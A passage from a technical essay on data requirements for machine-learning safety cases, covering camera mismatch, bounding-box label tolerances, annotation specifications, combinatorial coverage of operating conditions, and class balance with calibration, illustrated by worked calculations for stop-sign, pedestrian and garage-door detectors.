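mAP fell by an average of 19.6 percentage points compared with detectors trained and tested on the same cameras. When the training images came from the SUV and the test images from the subcompact, the average error in an object's position grew by 34 cm. The drop in mAP in that direction varied widely between detectors, from 52.7% to 17.3% for StreamPETR but only from 56.6% to 48.8% for BEVFormer-S. Embacher and colleagues think BEVFormer-S lost less because it works on a fixed grid around the car and uses the known camera positions to look up each grid point in the images, while detectors like StreamPETR overfit to one arrangement of cameras.

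A 50 cm difference in mounting could therefore be acceptable for one model and too large for another. But in AMLAS, developers write the data requirements in the third stage, before they choose the type of model in the fourth. They can set a tolerance strict enough for any model they might choose, or revise it later. The figures come from a simulator, and a detector that only draws boxes would probably be less affected, since it does not have to estimate distances.

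There is also evidence from real X-ray machines. In 2025, *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* reported a test of three AI systems that look for breast cancer. Such a system gives each examination a score and flags those above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on images from one manufacturer's machines and applied it to images from another's:

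| | Cancer detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set on Philips images, used on GE images | Down 30%, 13% and 33% | Down 78%, 39% and 70% |
| Threshold set on GE images, used on Philips images | Up 33%, 11% and 33% | Up 442%, 63% and 436% |

The women screened were similar in age, breast density and rate of cancer across the sites, so differences between patients are not the main explanation. Nobody retrained the systems for this comparison. A hospital could therefore buy a model trained on images from all the right machines and still miss cancers because somebody set its threshold using images from the wrong machine. The requirement about types A, B and C should also apply to the images used to set the threshold.

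Training on images from the wrong machines also reduces performance. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* found that models for estimating breast density did significantly better on images from the manufacturer whose images they were trained on than on images from other manufacturers. A model trained on images from a mix of manufacturers generalised best.

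When a model moves to a new hospital, the machines and the patients usually change together. *NeuroPlast* describes a chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases, but correctly cleared only 59.4% of people without pneumonia. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, also found that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests at new sites, while specificity fell by as much as 24%. These results show that performance varies by site, but an engineer can't use them to decide whether to write the requirement about the machine or the patients.

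Switching to a new camera sometimes reduces a detector's accuracy only slightly. *UniISP* (2026) presents a method for processing raw sensor readings. With this method, a detector trained on low-light images from a Sony sensor scored 32.1% mAP on images from a Nikon, 2.1 points below a baseline that used the raw data.

### Same resolution, different camera

The team in the stop sign example argued that its images satisfied DR1 partly because their resolution was identical to that of the vehicle's camera. Gauerhof and colleagues likewise accepted the format of a public data set because its cameras had a compatible resolution. But resolution doesn't determine how large an object appears. For a simple camera,

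size in pixels = focal length in pixels × true size ÷ distance.

Two cameras that both produce images of 1,280 by 960 pixels can show the same sign at different sizes. A stop sign 75 cm wide and 80 metres away appears about 9 pixels wide if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and about 14 pixels wide if it is 1,500. If a detector is trained only on images from the second camera, its training data might not include any signs as small as those it has to find with the first.

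Cameras also leave traces that people can hardly see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, photographed 730 scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then tested visual encoders, pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Given one photograph, the encoder had to pick out the other photograph of the same scene from a collection. Encoders consistently did worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the first photograph. One encoder's score fell from nearly perfect to below 85%. The similarity between two images evidently depended partly on the camera. Because this was a search task, it does not show how many stop signs a detector would miss.

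DR1 would be easier to check if it listed the properties that matter. For example, it could read, "Each image shall come from a camera whose focal length in pixels is within 5% of the vehicle camera's, or shall be rescaled to match, and its record shall state the exposure and compression settings." The 5% is invented, and to choose a real figure, a team would have to test how its detector's recall changes with the size of the sign.

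### Simulated images

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to it and requires, among other things, that pedestrians in the data be of a type that may appear in SMIRK's ODD. The team identified those types from the simulator's catalogue of objects, in which all the children are boys and all the road workers are men. The training images were made from the same catalogue, so they were almost certain to meet the requirement.

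Using simulated images is legitimate for SMIRK because its safety case covers only the simulated world. Using the same images for a real car would need much more justification. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that these do not matter for building a safe system. They add that the simulator may need its own assurance process.

One way to look for such gaps is to train on artificial images and test on the originals, as Embacher and colleagues did inside their simulator. They used a neural network to redraw each scene from the original camera positions. Five of the six detectors trained on these images lost between 4 and 6 points of mAP compared with training on the originals. The sixth, BEVDet, fell from 44.2% to 24.6%. Whether artificial images are close enough to the originals seems to depend on the model, as it does for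 camera position.

Artificial images can also reduce a mismatch. When the researchers redrew the SUV images as if the subcompact's cameras had taken them and trained on the redrawn images, the average loss on the subcompact fell from 18.5 points to 7.8.

Simulation has a clear advantage in accuracy. SMIRK's simulator records exactly which pixels belong to the pedestrian, and a script turns them into a bounding box, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand.

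### Weights trained on other people's data

Developers usually build a detector by taking the weights (the parameters) of an existing model and continuing to train it on their own images. The stop sign team considers starting from a model used in an autonomous truck because the driving scenes are similar. The five data requirements apply to the images the team collects, but nobody checks the images used to train the truck's model against them. Those images also affect the finished model, and a truck's camera may well sit more than 50 cm higher than a car's.

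Further training may not remove what the model learned before. The risk is greatest when developers freeze the inherited part, because this also keeps its quirks. Ramos and colleagues examined 47 frozen encoders. They covered 95% of each image and trained a simple classifier to guess the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's output. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time for every encoder trained to match images with text, and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% for a random guess among the nine manufacturers. The researchers could not establish the cause, partly because many of the original training sets are private.

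Requiring every image used in training or pretraining to be relevant would therefore rule out most inherited weights, or at least make compliance impossible to check. Gauerhof and colleagues do want irrelevant data kept out of the data set. This is easiest to defend for verification data, because results on images from the wrong camera apply to a different system. In development, irrelevant images often help, which is why developers reuse weights. It would be more workable to require a record of where the weights came from, and to include pairs of test images that show the same scene through the old camera and the new one. If the detector finds the sign in one image and misses it in the other, its performance depends on the camera.

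### From a position limit to a label tolerance

Accuracy requirements mostly concern labels, and engineers can sometimes calculate how accurate a label has to be. Gauerhof and colleagues require the car's detector to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. They also require that every pedestrian has a correct label, and that each label's bounding box contains the whole pedestrian and is no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would.

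The first of these requirements is directly linked to the 50 cm limit. If a label leaves out an arm or a leg, a tester who compares the detector's box with that label could pass a detector that breaks the limit. The 10% is meant to prevent labellers from drawing huge boxes, which would mark free space as occupied and make the car unusable. Gauerhof and colleagues do not derive this figure from the 50 cm.

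To check whether the two are compatible, suppose again that the car estimates distance from the size of the box, here its height in a single camera's image. The camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a person 1.7 metres tall stands 50 metres away.

- Height in the image: 1,000 × 1.7 ÷ 50 = 34 pixels
- Height of a box 10% too tall: 37.4 pixels
- Distance inferred from that box: 1,000 × 1.7 ÷ 37.4 = 45.5 metres

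The label complies with the 10% rule, and the inferred distance is wrong by about 4.5 metres, or nine times the limit. The same calculation at other distances gives:

| True distance | Height of the person | Error from a box 10% too tall | Excess height that keeps the error within 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 340 pixels | 0.45 m | 38 pixels (11%) |
| 10 m | 170 pixels | 0.9 m | 9 pixels (5%) |
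| 25 m | 68 pixels | 2.3 m | 1.4 pixels (2%) |
| 50 m | 34 pixels | 4.5 m | 0.3 pixels (1%) |

For this car, the 10% rule is strict enough only up to about 5.5 metres. At 50 metres, where Gauerhof and colleagues want the car to decide whether to stop, a labeller would have to place the edges of the box to within a third of a pixel, which nobody can do reliably by hand. Even perfect boxes would not meet the position limit, because people differ in height. If a person is 1.8 metres tall and the distance is calculated for a height of 1.7, the result is almost 3 metres too short. A team trying to derive a label tolerance would therefore find that it needs a different sensor or a looser position limit.

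The same 50 cm limit is easy to meet sideways. At 50 metres one pixel covers 5 cm, so a box could be off by 10 pixels, roughly the width of the person, before it reached the limit. A single percentage for "any dimension" is therefore stricter than necessary sideways and far too loose in the other direction.

The car in the paper has a stereo camera, which measures distance from the shift between its left and right images and does not need the height of the box. An oversized box can still make the distance estimate too large if it includes part of a wall behind the pedestrian and the software averages the distances of everything inside. Preventing this requires a different kind of tolerance, perhaps a limit on the share of background in the box.

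The consistency of the errors also matters. If every box were 10% too tall, a model would probably learn to draw boxes 10% too tall, and engineers could correct for this by dividing the heights by 1.1. But the 10% rule allows one labeller to draw tight boxes and another to draw loose ones, and no single correction works for both.

Hawkins and colleagues instead use the same 10% sentence as an ML safety requirement on the boxes the *model* produces. If testers measure the model's boxes against labels that may themselves be 10% too large, the model can pass with a box 21% larger than the person.

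### When experts disagree about the label

A pedestrian has a true position even if the labeller misjudges it, but for some medical images there may be no better source of truth than specialists' opinions, which differ. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and others in which three retinal specialists labelled images for a model. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority votes with labels settled through adjudication, the same model's errors fell by 30%. If the model was the same, many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the labels.

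In such cases a requirement can specify the labelling procedure, including who is qualified to label, how many people label each image independently, and how they settle disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that detects bush fires from satellite images, where at least three people agree on each label.

The procedure for combining labels has a large effect on the error rate. If three labellers each get a yes-or-no label wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote will be wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the team accepts only unanimous labels, about 0.1% of those will be wrong, but the labellers will disagree on 27% of the images, and somebody will have to adjudicate these. Discarding them would remove the hardest cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. The figures assume independent errors, which labellers trained from the same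 faulty manual would not make. The requirement should therefore also specify that the team keeps disputed images and records the individual labels.

### DARS: a format for annotation requirements

Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, argue that general data requirements do not cover labelling, which they call annotation, adequately. The first of the two documents they propose is the Annotation Negotiation Card, which the carmaker, its supplier and the annotation company fill in together before work begins. It covers the system's purpose, the conditions of use, legal constraints, tools and class definitions, quality checks, and who may change the rules.

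The second document, the Scenario-Based Annotation Specification, contains the individual requirements. Each follows a pattern: when something occurs in a given context, the annotator shall take a certain action, sometimes with a constraint. Each requirement also has a reason, an acceptance test, a visual example and a link back to the Card. The specification has separate types of requirement for standard cases, edge cases, and exceptions in which the annotator should flag the image instead of labelling it as usual.

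Peng and colleagues demonstrate the format on an emergency braking system for cities. The Card defines a pedestrian as a live person on foot, including somebody pushing a bicycle, and a rider as a person on a bicycle, e-scooter or similar vehicle. Riders are labelled separately because they move faster, so the car may have to brake earlier. A person in a wheelchair counts as a rider but gets an extra label because their expected speed is lower. Annotators must ignore reflections of people in shop windows, which could otherwise make the car brake when no one is there. If a pedestrian is partly hidden, annotators must draw the box around the whole estimated body, down to where the feet probably touch the ground, because the software that predicts the person's path needs that point.

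These reasons improve on DR3, which requires a box around the whole stop sign without explaining why. The numbers are less convincing. The template's example acceptance test is an intersection over union of 0.95 with the true box. This is stricter than the 10% rule, because a box 10% too tall scores only 0.91. But a box 5% too tall passes, and in the single-camera example it would still shift the person's estimated position by about 2.4 metres. For a hidden pedestrian, there is no true box to compare with, only another estimate. The Card also requires annotators to find more than 99% of road users, and it counts a missed road user within 50 metres as a safety failure. In a batch showing 5,000 people, annotators could miss 49 and still pass. DARS links each requirement up to the Card, but the demonstration doesn't derive the Card's figures from a hazard.

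To evaluate DARS, Peng and colleagues used 18 types of annotation error and 44 root causes from earlier interviews with practitioners. They judged that the Card addresses 29 of the causes and the Specification 18, with some overlap, and that DARS addresses at least one cause of every type of error. The causes it does not address include annotator fatigue. The researchers made these judgements themselves and acknowledge that the mapping may reflect their bias. No annotator labelled images with DARS in the evaluation, so its effect on the number of wrong labels was not measured. The researchers plan workshops with carmakers and suppliers, followed by trials in working annotation projects.

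## Completeness: covering the conditions of use

Completeness requirements state which conditions the data must include. Without them, a collection of relevant, correctly labelled images might still have no image of a half-hidden stop sign in fog.

No data set contains every scene a car might meet, so completeness is always relative to a list of dimensions, and that list needs at least as much scrutiny as the data. If a team deletes snow from the list, a data set without snow counts as complete, even though the car will still drive in snow.

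### Where the list comes from

In the stop sign example, Paterson and colleagues take the list from the six features in the robustness requirement MLR2. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the list comes from the ODD instead. If the ODD includes driving at all hours, the data should cover all times of day, with sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and urban street lighting.

A requirement can name a measurable dimension but set the wrong range for it. Another of their examples is a model that estimates the life expectancy of patients with liver failure from blood tests. The data should include at least patients with levels of bilirubin, a waste product that the liver removes, from 5.13 to 32.49. This appears to be a normal range (0.3 to 1.9 milligrams per decilitre) converted to another unit. Patients with liver failure often have much higher levels, so a data set without the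 sickest patients could meet the requirement.

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a more systematic way to build the list. Situation coverage measures how many of the situations a system may face appear in a set of tests or, in this case, requirements. They apply it to faults in a car's camera, in three stages:

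1. Experts go through a published list of 30 things that can degrade the camera, such as a scratched lens or an unstable power supply. They drop any that affect only the frame rate or the number of lost frames. The resulting table has 22 factors, each with two or three states, and notes which factors tend to occur together.
2. The team combines the states into five grids, one for each type of factor: manufacturing, ageing, usage, environment and interaction with the rest of the car. After removing impossible combinations, the grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows.
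3. Each row becomes a condition attached to a performance requirement. For example, the detector shall identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away under the conditions in row 1, where the camera has no faults.

The five grids contain 252 situations in total, which a team could plausibly handle, but the method combines factors only within a type. Scratches belong to usage and low light belongs to environment, so no row covers a scratched lens in low light. Combining all five grids would give about 80 million situations. Removing impossible combinations hardly shrinks the grids. For four of them, the published size equals the product of the numbers of listed states, and only the usage grid shrinks, from 144 rows to 108. This position paper tests no model and leaves the question of which situations matter most to future work.

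### Cutting quantities into levels

Rain, light and distance vary continuously, so a team has to divide them into levels before it can count combinations. Hawkins and colleagues want an argument for the levels chosen. Their road sign example has eight levels of occlusion, from 0 to 70% in steps of ten, while the 2025 table by Paterson and colleagues has three (none, 10% and 50%), and neither document explains its choice. A data set could satisfy the 2025 table without containing any sign that is 30% or 70% hidden.

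Some definitions of levels are no use for collecting data. Shahbeigi and colleagues classify a scratch on the lens as "low" if AI perception can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs object detection. The level of a scratch could therefore vary between detectors, and the team usually has to collect its data before it has a detector. Defining the levels by scratch width in pixels would avoid this problem.

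Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center give clearer reasons for some of their levels in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They examine data for VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divide 3,000 feet of relative altitude into 100 bins of 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and the last 60 seconds before the closest approach into one-second bins. Bins that are too wide can hide a dangerous gap, but making them too narrow produces more combinations than anyone can test. In principle, they want narrower bins wherever a small change matters more for safety, but for simplicity the case study uses bins of equal width within each variable.

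A team with a prototype can also check its levels by experiment. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting a model's mAP against the amount of fog to find the point where it no longer meets MLR1. If the curve drops steeply between "low" and "medium" fog, the team probably needs another level there.

### Counting the combinations

Once each dimension is divided into levels, the number of combinations is the product of the number of levels in each dimension. A single combination, such as a stop sign in heavy rain at noon with no occlusion, is often called a cell.

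| Example | Calculation | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Road signs, AMLAS guidance of 2021 | 43 signs × 7 times of day × 7 kinds of weather × 8 levels of occlusion | 16,856 |
| Stop signs, feature table of 2025 | 4 rain × 4 fog × 4 glare × 3 light × 3 obscuration × 3 damage | 1,728 |
| The same features for 43 signs | 1,728 × 43 | 74,304 |
| VerticalCAS, all five variables | 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 | 55,296,000 |

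Paterson and colleagues want the features to be present for all classes, so the third row is closer to their requirement for a full road sign detector. Adding distance in four bands would raise that row's count to almost 300,000. For comparison, the test set of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which covers 43 kinds of road sign, has 12,630 images. That is too few to fill the 16,856 cells of the 2021 example, even if every image fell into a different cell.

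Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot achieve completeness. They still want teams to count what the data covers, so that they can see exactly what is missing, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team then has to explain why each gap does not threaten safety.

DR5 requires only "viable" combinations, so a team can remove some cells. If the team wrongly assumes that glare comes only from the sun and cannot occur in the dark, it will remove 432 of the 1,728 cells. Some of these are among the cells it most needs, because oncoming headlights also cause glare.

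Stefani and colleagues exclude encounters that are physically impossible. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute cannot close a gap of 1,500 feet in ten seconds. They also exclude encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, because they consider these not critical. This second exclusion is riskier, because a faulty model might output a climb instruction when the pilot is safely descending away from the other aircraft, and a test set without such encounters would not reveal the fault.

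These exclusions reduce 192,000 cells to 76,416. A much larger reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, comes from giving two variables a single level each: the previous advice to the pilot and the other aircraft's vertical speed. The researchers then checked 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data. The rows filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 left after the exclusions (2.62%). Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but the result shows that a data set's size is a poor guide to its completeness. The program also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new simulated encounters.

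### Pairs, triples and a gap between them

Software testers deal with the same explosion by covering small combinations. Experience with ordinary software suggests that interactions between only a few inputs cause nearly all failures, as Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) recall in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They apply the idea to data with this measure:

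*t*-way coverage = number of different *t*-way combinations in the data ÷ number of valid *t*-way combinations

A *t*-way combination is a choice of *t* features with one level for each. With *t* = 2, "heavy rain and dark" is one combination. If every combination is valid, the 2025 feature table contains 183 pairs:

- Rain, fog and glare have four levels each: 3 pairs of features × 16 = 48
- One of those with light, obscuration or damage, which have three levels each: 9 × 12 = 108
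- Light, obscuration and damage with one another: 3 × 9 = 27

Each image contains 15 pairs, so about 20 well-chosen images can cover all 183 pairs, whereas covering every full combination takes at least 1,728 images. This reduction makes pairwise coverage attractive, and the developers of the simulated braking system SMIRK used it to choose their test scenarios. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency also anticipates pairwise coverage but does not specify how to quantify completeness.

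Pairwise coverage can miss a dangerous combination of three conditions. Take three features with two levels each and a data set of four images:

| Image | Fog | Light | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Normal | Fully visible |
| 2 | None | Dark | Half hidden |
| 3 | High | Normal | Half hidden |
| 4 | High | Dark | Fully visible |

Any two columns contain all four pairs, so pairwise coverage is 12 out of 12. But only four of the eight triples appear, and the missing ones include a half-hidden sign in fog and darkness. Paterson and colleagues give almost this combination as an example of images to add to the verification data because human drivers or earlier autonomous systems are known to struggle with them.

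Real failures can involve three conditions too. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-condition failure, in which a camera did not recognise a white truck against a bright sky, and a three-condition failure involving the car's angle, rain and the direction of the sun. Requiring all triples would catch the second kind, but the 2025 table has 847 of them. Coverage can also fall quickly as combinations grow. In figures collected by NIST, the US standards institute, one set of tests for spacecraft control software covered 94% of pairs, 83% of triples, 67% of four-way combinations and 54% of five-way ones.

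### Does coverage predict a model's errors?

Cody and colleagues trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it normally has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and the image's position on a 25-region map, produced by another neural network, that groups similar images. Accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 17% at 90 degrees, while the share of pairs of feature values in the training images that did not appear in the test images rose from 0 to 28%. They present this as evidence that coverage and error are correlated.

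For a data requirement, however, the relevant figure is the share of pairs in the *test* images that were absent from the training data. That share stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%.

The results for individual images are more useful. At 45 degrees, the classifier got 49% of images right when every pair in the image had appeared in training, but only 18% when at least one pair was new. A new pair was therefore a good warning sign of misclassification. But the classifier also got many images with no new pairs wrong, about half of them at 45 degrees and 79% at 90 degrees.

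*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) tries to make such measures more reliable. It notes that their usefulness had depended heavily on the data set, and uses a learned description of the images that puts different classes further apart.

Two experiments from 2026 examined combinations of conditions in testing instead of training. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied four models that answer questions about pictures. They altered each picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, at four strengths each. This gave 400 combined conditions for each of 1,500 questions. They then considered only the questions that a model answered correctly both unaltered and with each alteration alone. The two strongest models failed on 26% and 29% of these questions under at least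 one combination, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined trials.

They also compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 conditions. Sets that covered every pair of factor values (pairwise coverage) found, on average, 51% to 57% of the questions that failed somewhere in the full grid. Random choice found fewer, 40% to 46%, and starting with the strongest alterations found more, 61% to 68%.

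*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) measured how often a model stayed correct under one or two alterations, then trained a second program to predict the result for three or four. Across five tasks, including German road signs, the overall prediction error was below 7 percentage points. It reached 10.9 points when all three alterations were severe, which could make the prediction wrong about whether a detector meets a 95% target.

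These results are compatible. Arif and colleagues predict an average over many images, which can change fairly smoothly as conditions get worse. Wan and Wang look for the individual questions that fail, which are scattered over the grid. A team can probably use pairs to estimate average performance in fog, but pairs are unlikely to find the particular sign that the detector misses.

An empty cell also has different consequences in training and test data. It may do no harm in training data, because the model may generalise. At 15 degrees, Cody and colleagues' classifier correctly classified 81% of images with an unfamiliar pair. An empty cell in test data means nobody knows how the model performs there. Yet Paterson and colleagues require completeness for development data and exempt verification data, which should over-represent difficult cases. The developers' internal test data would then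 have to fill the remaining cells.

### The argument from coverage

To use completeness as support for safety, a team needs an argument along these lines:

1. The list includes every dimension that materially affects the detector.
2. The levels are fine enough that the detector performs similarly throughout each cell.
3. Each cell has enough samples.
4. Synthetic samples used to fill cells are as good as real ones for this purpose.
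5. Therefore, the data make it possible to build a detector that meets its robustness requirements throughout the ODD.

One objection to the first premise is that a team can't list a condition nobody has thought of. In an experiment by Cody and colleagues, leaving out only the map of similar images made the correlation between coverage and error disappear, because the remaining features hardly change when a digit rotates.

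The stop sign table has an omission too, because MLR2 leaves out distance to the sign. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five detectors on stop signs, mostly in a driving simulator. Fog and a low sun reduced performance most. Obstructed signs also reduced it, and bad weather combined with obstructions was worse still. These results support several of the features in MLR2, but the effects also grew with distance. Distance matters even more in the wet, because the car has to recognise the sign from further away when bad weather already makes that harder. By the paper's formula, a car travelling at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet.

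A team can reasonably treat the list as provisional and add dimensions as it finds failures, but this works only if the tests can reveal a missing dimension. If the team uses the same list to collect its test data, the training and test sets may lack the same condition. Some test data should therefore come from ordinary drives that nobody planned around the list.

Wan and Wang's results are a problem for the second premise. For the two strongest models, 11% to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed at a lower strength, many of them only one step below the maximum. This is partly because each strength used a fresh alteration, so a stronger version might misspell a different word. Images have the same problem, since two signs that are both 50% hidden may have different halves covered. The team can respond with finer levels, but it makes more sense to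 split only the levels between which performance changes sharply, because splitting every level in the 2025 table in two would multiply the number of cells by 64, to 110,592. It also makes sense to record which part of the sign is hidden.

The third premise is weak if one sample fills a cell, as it does for Stefani and colleagues. They call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety because it shows that a region was exercised, not that the model behaves correctly there. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain why one sample guarantees less for ML than for ordinary software. Many software faults appear every time the triggering combination occurs, so one test can find them, but a model learns from repetition and may hardly change after seeing a combination once.

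Each cell also needs more than one test image. In Wan and Wang's grid, the worst pairing, blurred pictures with mistyped letters, made one model fail in 4% of trials. If a detector failed that often in some cell, testers would need about 73 independent images of that cell for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing all 1,728 cells to that standard would take about 126,000 images.

One option is to set a minimum number of examples per cell based on the risk, which DR5 doesn't do. Another is to use information from neighbouring cells, as Arif and colleagues do when they predict triples from pairs. Neither fully solves the problem. In a pilot study with several classical ML algorithms, Lanus and colleagues found that uneven numbers of combinations sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it, and that adding data did not always remove the effect. How common each cell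 should be is a question of balance.

The fourth premise matters most in the cells that are hardest to fill. Paterson and colleagues found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. An image with rain drawn on it may lack the water on the windscreen, the spray from other cars and the reflections on the road, so a detector could learn to handle the drawn rain and still fail in real rain. Vassilev and colleagues warn that simulated data alone are insufficient for training in high-risk environments. They compared their simulated results with real drives, but only qualitatively.

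The best reply is to use synthetic images for training and real ones for testing. If a detector trained partly on synthetic rain performs well on enough real images of heavy rain, it matters little how realistic the training images were. A completeness requirement could therefore specify separate counts for the two kinds, with a minimum number of real test images for each cell. This works for rain, which a team can wait for, but not for a child running in front of a fast car, which Hawkins and colleagues mention as a case where collecting real data is not practicable. For such cells, the team has to show that the simulation is realistic enough, however many synthetic images it adds.

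## Balance: how often each case should appear

Balance is about how often each case appears in the data, which a completeness requirement doesn't specify. A team could satisfy DR5, the completeness requirement in the stop sign example, with one image for each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions. Three quarters of these images would show fog, and only one would show an undamaged, fully visible sign in normal light on a clear, dry day without glare. A detector trained on this set would get almost no examples of the conditions in which the car usually drives.

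Hawkins and colleagues distinguish balance between classes from balance between features such as weather or gender, and want statements about both. A garage-door data set with 5,000 images of people and 5,000 of empty doorways has balanced classes, even if every person in it wears summer clothes. Hawkins and colleagues also require a team to note and justify any imbalance between classes. At least two targets other than equal numbers are reasonable, though this requirement makes equal numbers look like the default.

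### Equal numbers, operating frequencies or harm

Suppose the garage camera takes pictures whenever the door is closing. Nobody is there in 98.9% of them, an adult is there in 1%, and a child in 0.1%. The manufacturer judges that missing an adult is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and missing a child 500 times as bad. (All these numbers are invented.) A set of 10,000 images could then have any of these make-ups:

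| Target | Nobody | Adult | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers per class | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Frequencies met in operation | 9,890 | 100 | 10 |
| Frequencies multiplied by the cost of an error | about 4,000 | about 4,000 | about 2,000 |

The argument for using equal numbers of images per class is that a common class can otherwise dominate training. A model that always reports an empty doorway would be right 98.9% of the time. But the mix that equal numbers produce depends on how the team defines its classes. If it merges adults and children into "person", the share of images with somebody in them drops from two thirds to a half, even though conditions at the door are the same.

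Using operating frequencies lets the team read the model's scores as probabilities, as the next part explains. However, as the table shows, it also leaves only ten pictures of children, which is too few to learn from. The team could collect a hundred times as many images, but nearly all of the extra ones would show an empty garage.

Weighting by harm means including more images of the cases where errors do the most damage. A team using it must decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed child. Many teams would rather not write that number down, but the calculation below shows that they choose one anyway.

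### What class frequency does to a score

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, of the images it scores 0.8 for "person", 80% show a person. A classifier calibrated on its training data will usually be miscalibrated in use if people are rarer there than in training.

The correction is easiest in odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image shows a person are the odds before anybody looks at it, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the image itself points to a person. Changing the class frequency changes only the odds before looking, as long as the people in the training images resemble those met in use. Therefore:

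odds in use = odds according to the model × (odds of the class in use ÷ odds of the class in training)

Take a model trained on images of which 50% show a person, and install it where 1% do. The odds of the class are 1 in training and 1/99 in use, so every score has to come down by a factor of 99 in odds:

| Model's score | Odds according to the model | Odds in use | True probability of a person |
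|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/99 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1/11 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 50% |

The system also needs a threshold at which to act. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, and *p* the true probability that somebody is there. Stopping the door has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and letting it close has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Stopping is the cheaper choice when *p* is greater than

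C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If the door stops at a score of 0.5, it stops at a true probability of 1%. That is the right threshold only if C_FN is 99 times C_FP. A team that requires equal numbers and leaves the threshold at 0.5 is therefore treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, probably without noticing.

For a garage door, a ratio of 99 might be too low. If missing a person were 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the door should stop once the true probability that a person is present reaches about 0.1%, which corresponds to a score of 0.09 from this model. The implied ratio also depends on the site. Where only one image in 1,000 shows a person, the same model and threshold imply a ratio of 999.

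The harm-weighted target accounts for the harm of each kind of error in the data itself, so 0.5 becomes the right threshold. If people appear in 1% of images and missing a person is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the target is 50% of each class. Equal numbers are therefore a special case of weighting by harm, in which the ratio of harms depends on how rare the class is.

### Evidence on rebalancing

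Developers can even out unequal classes in several ways. Random undersampling removes samples of the common class, and random oversampling duplicates samples of the rare one. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates new samples of the rare class by interpolating between similar existing ones.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, applied all three to models that predict medical outcomes, using ten data sets that cover 605,842 patients. Each time, they balanced the training data to have equal numbers of cases with and without the outcome, and left the test data unchanged. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the models ranked patients. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Rebalancing typically lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01. The only noticeable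 improvement was for low blood sugar in intensive care, where the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Calibration generally got worse, including in that case.

Their results also allow a check of the odds formula. The calibration intercept measures how far a model's predictions are from reality on a scale of the natural logarithm of the odds, where zero is ideal and a negative value means that the model overestimates the risk. The formula predicts what the intercept should be after a model learns from equal numbers. (The predictions in this table are not in the paper.)

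| Outcome | Share of patients or records with it | Predicted intercept | Measured after undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Pima women | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.63 |
| Diabetes, US survey | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Weekly low blood sugar | 9.6% | −2.24 | −1.02 |

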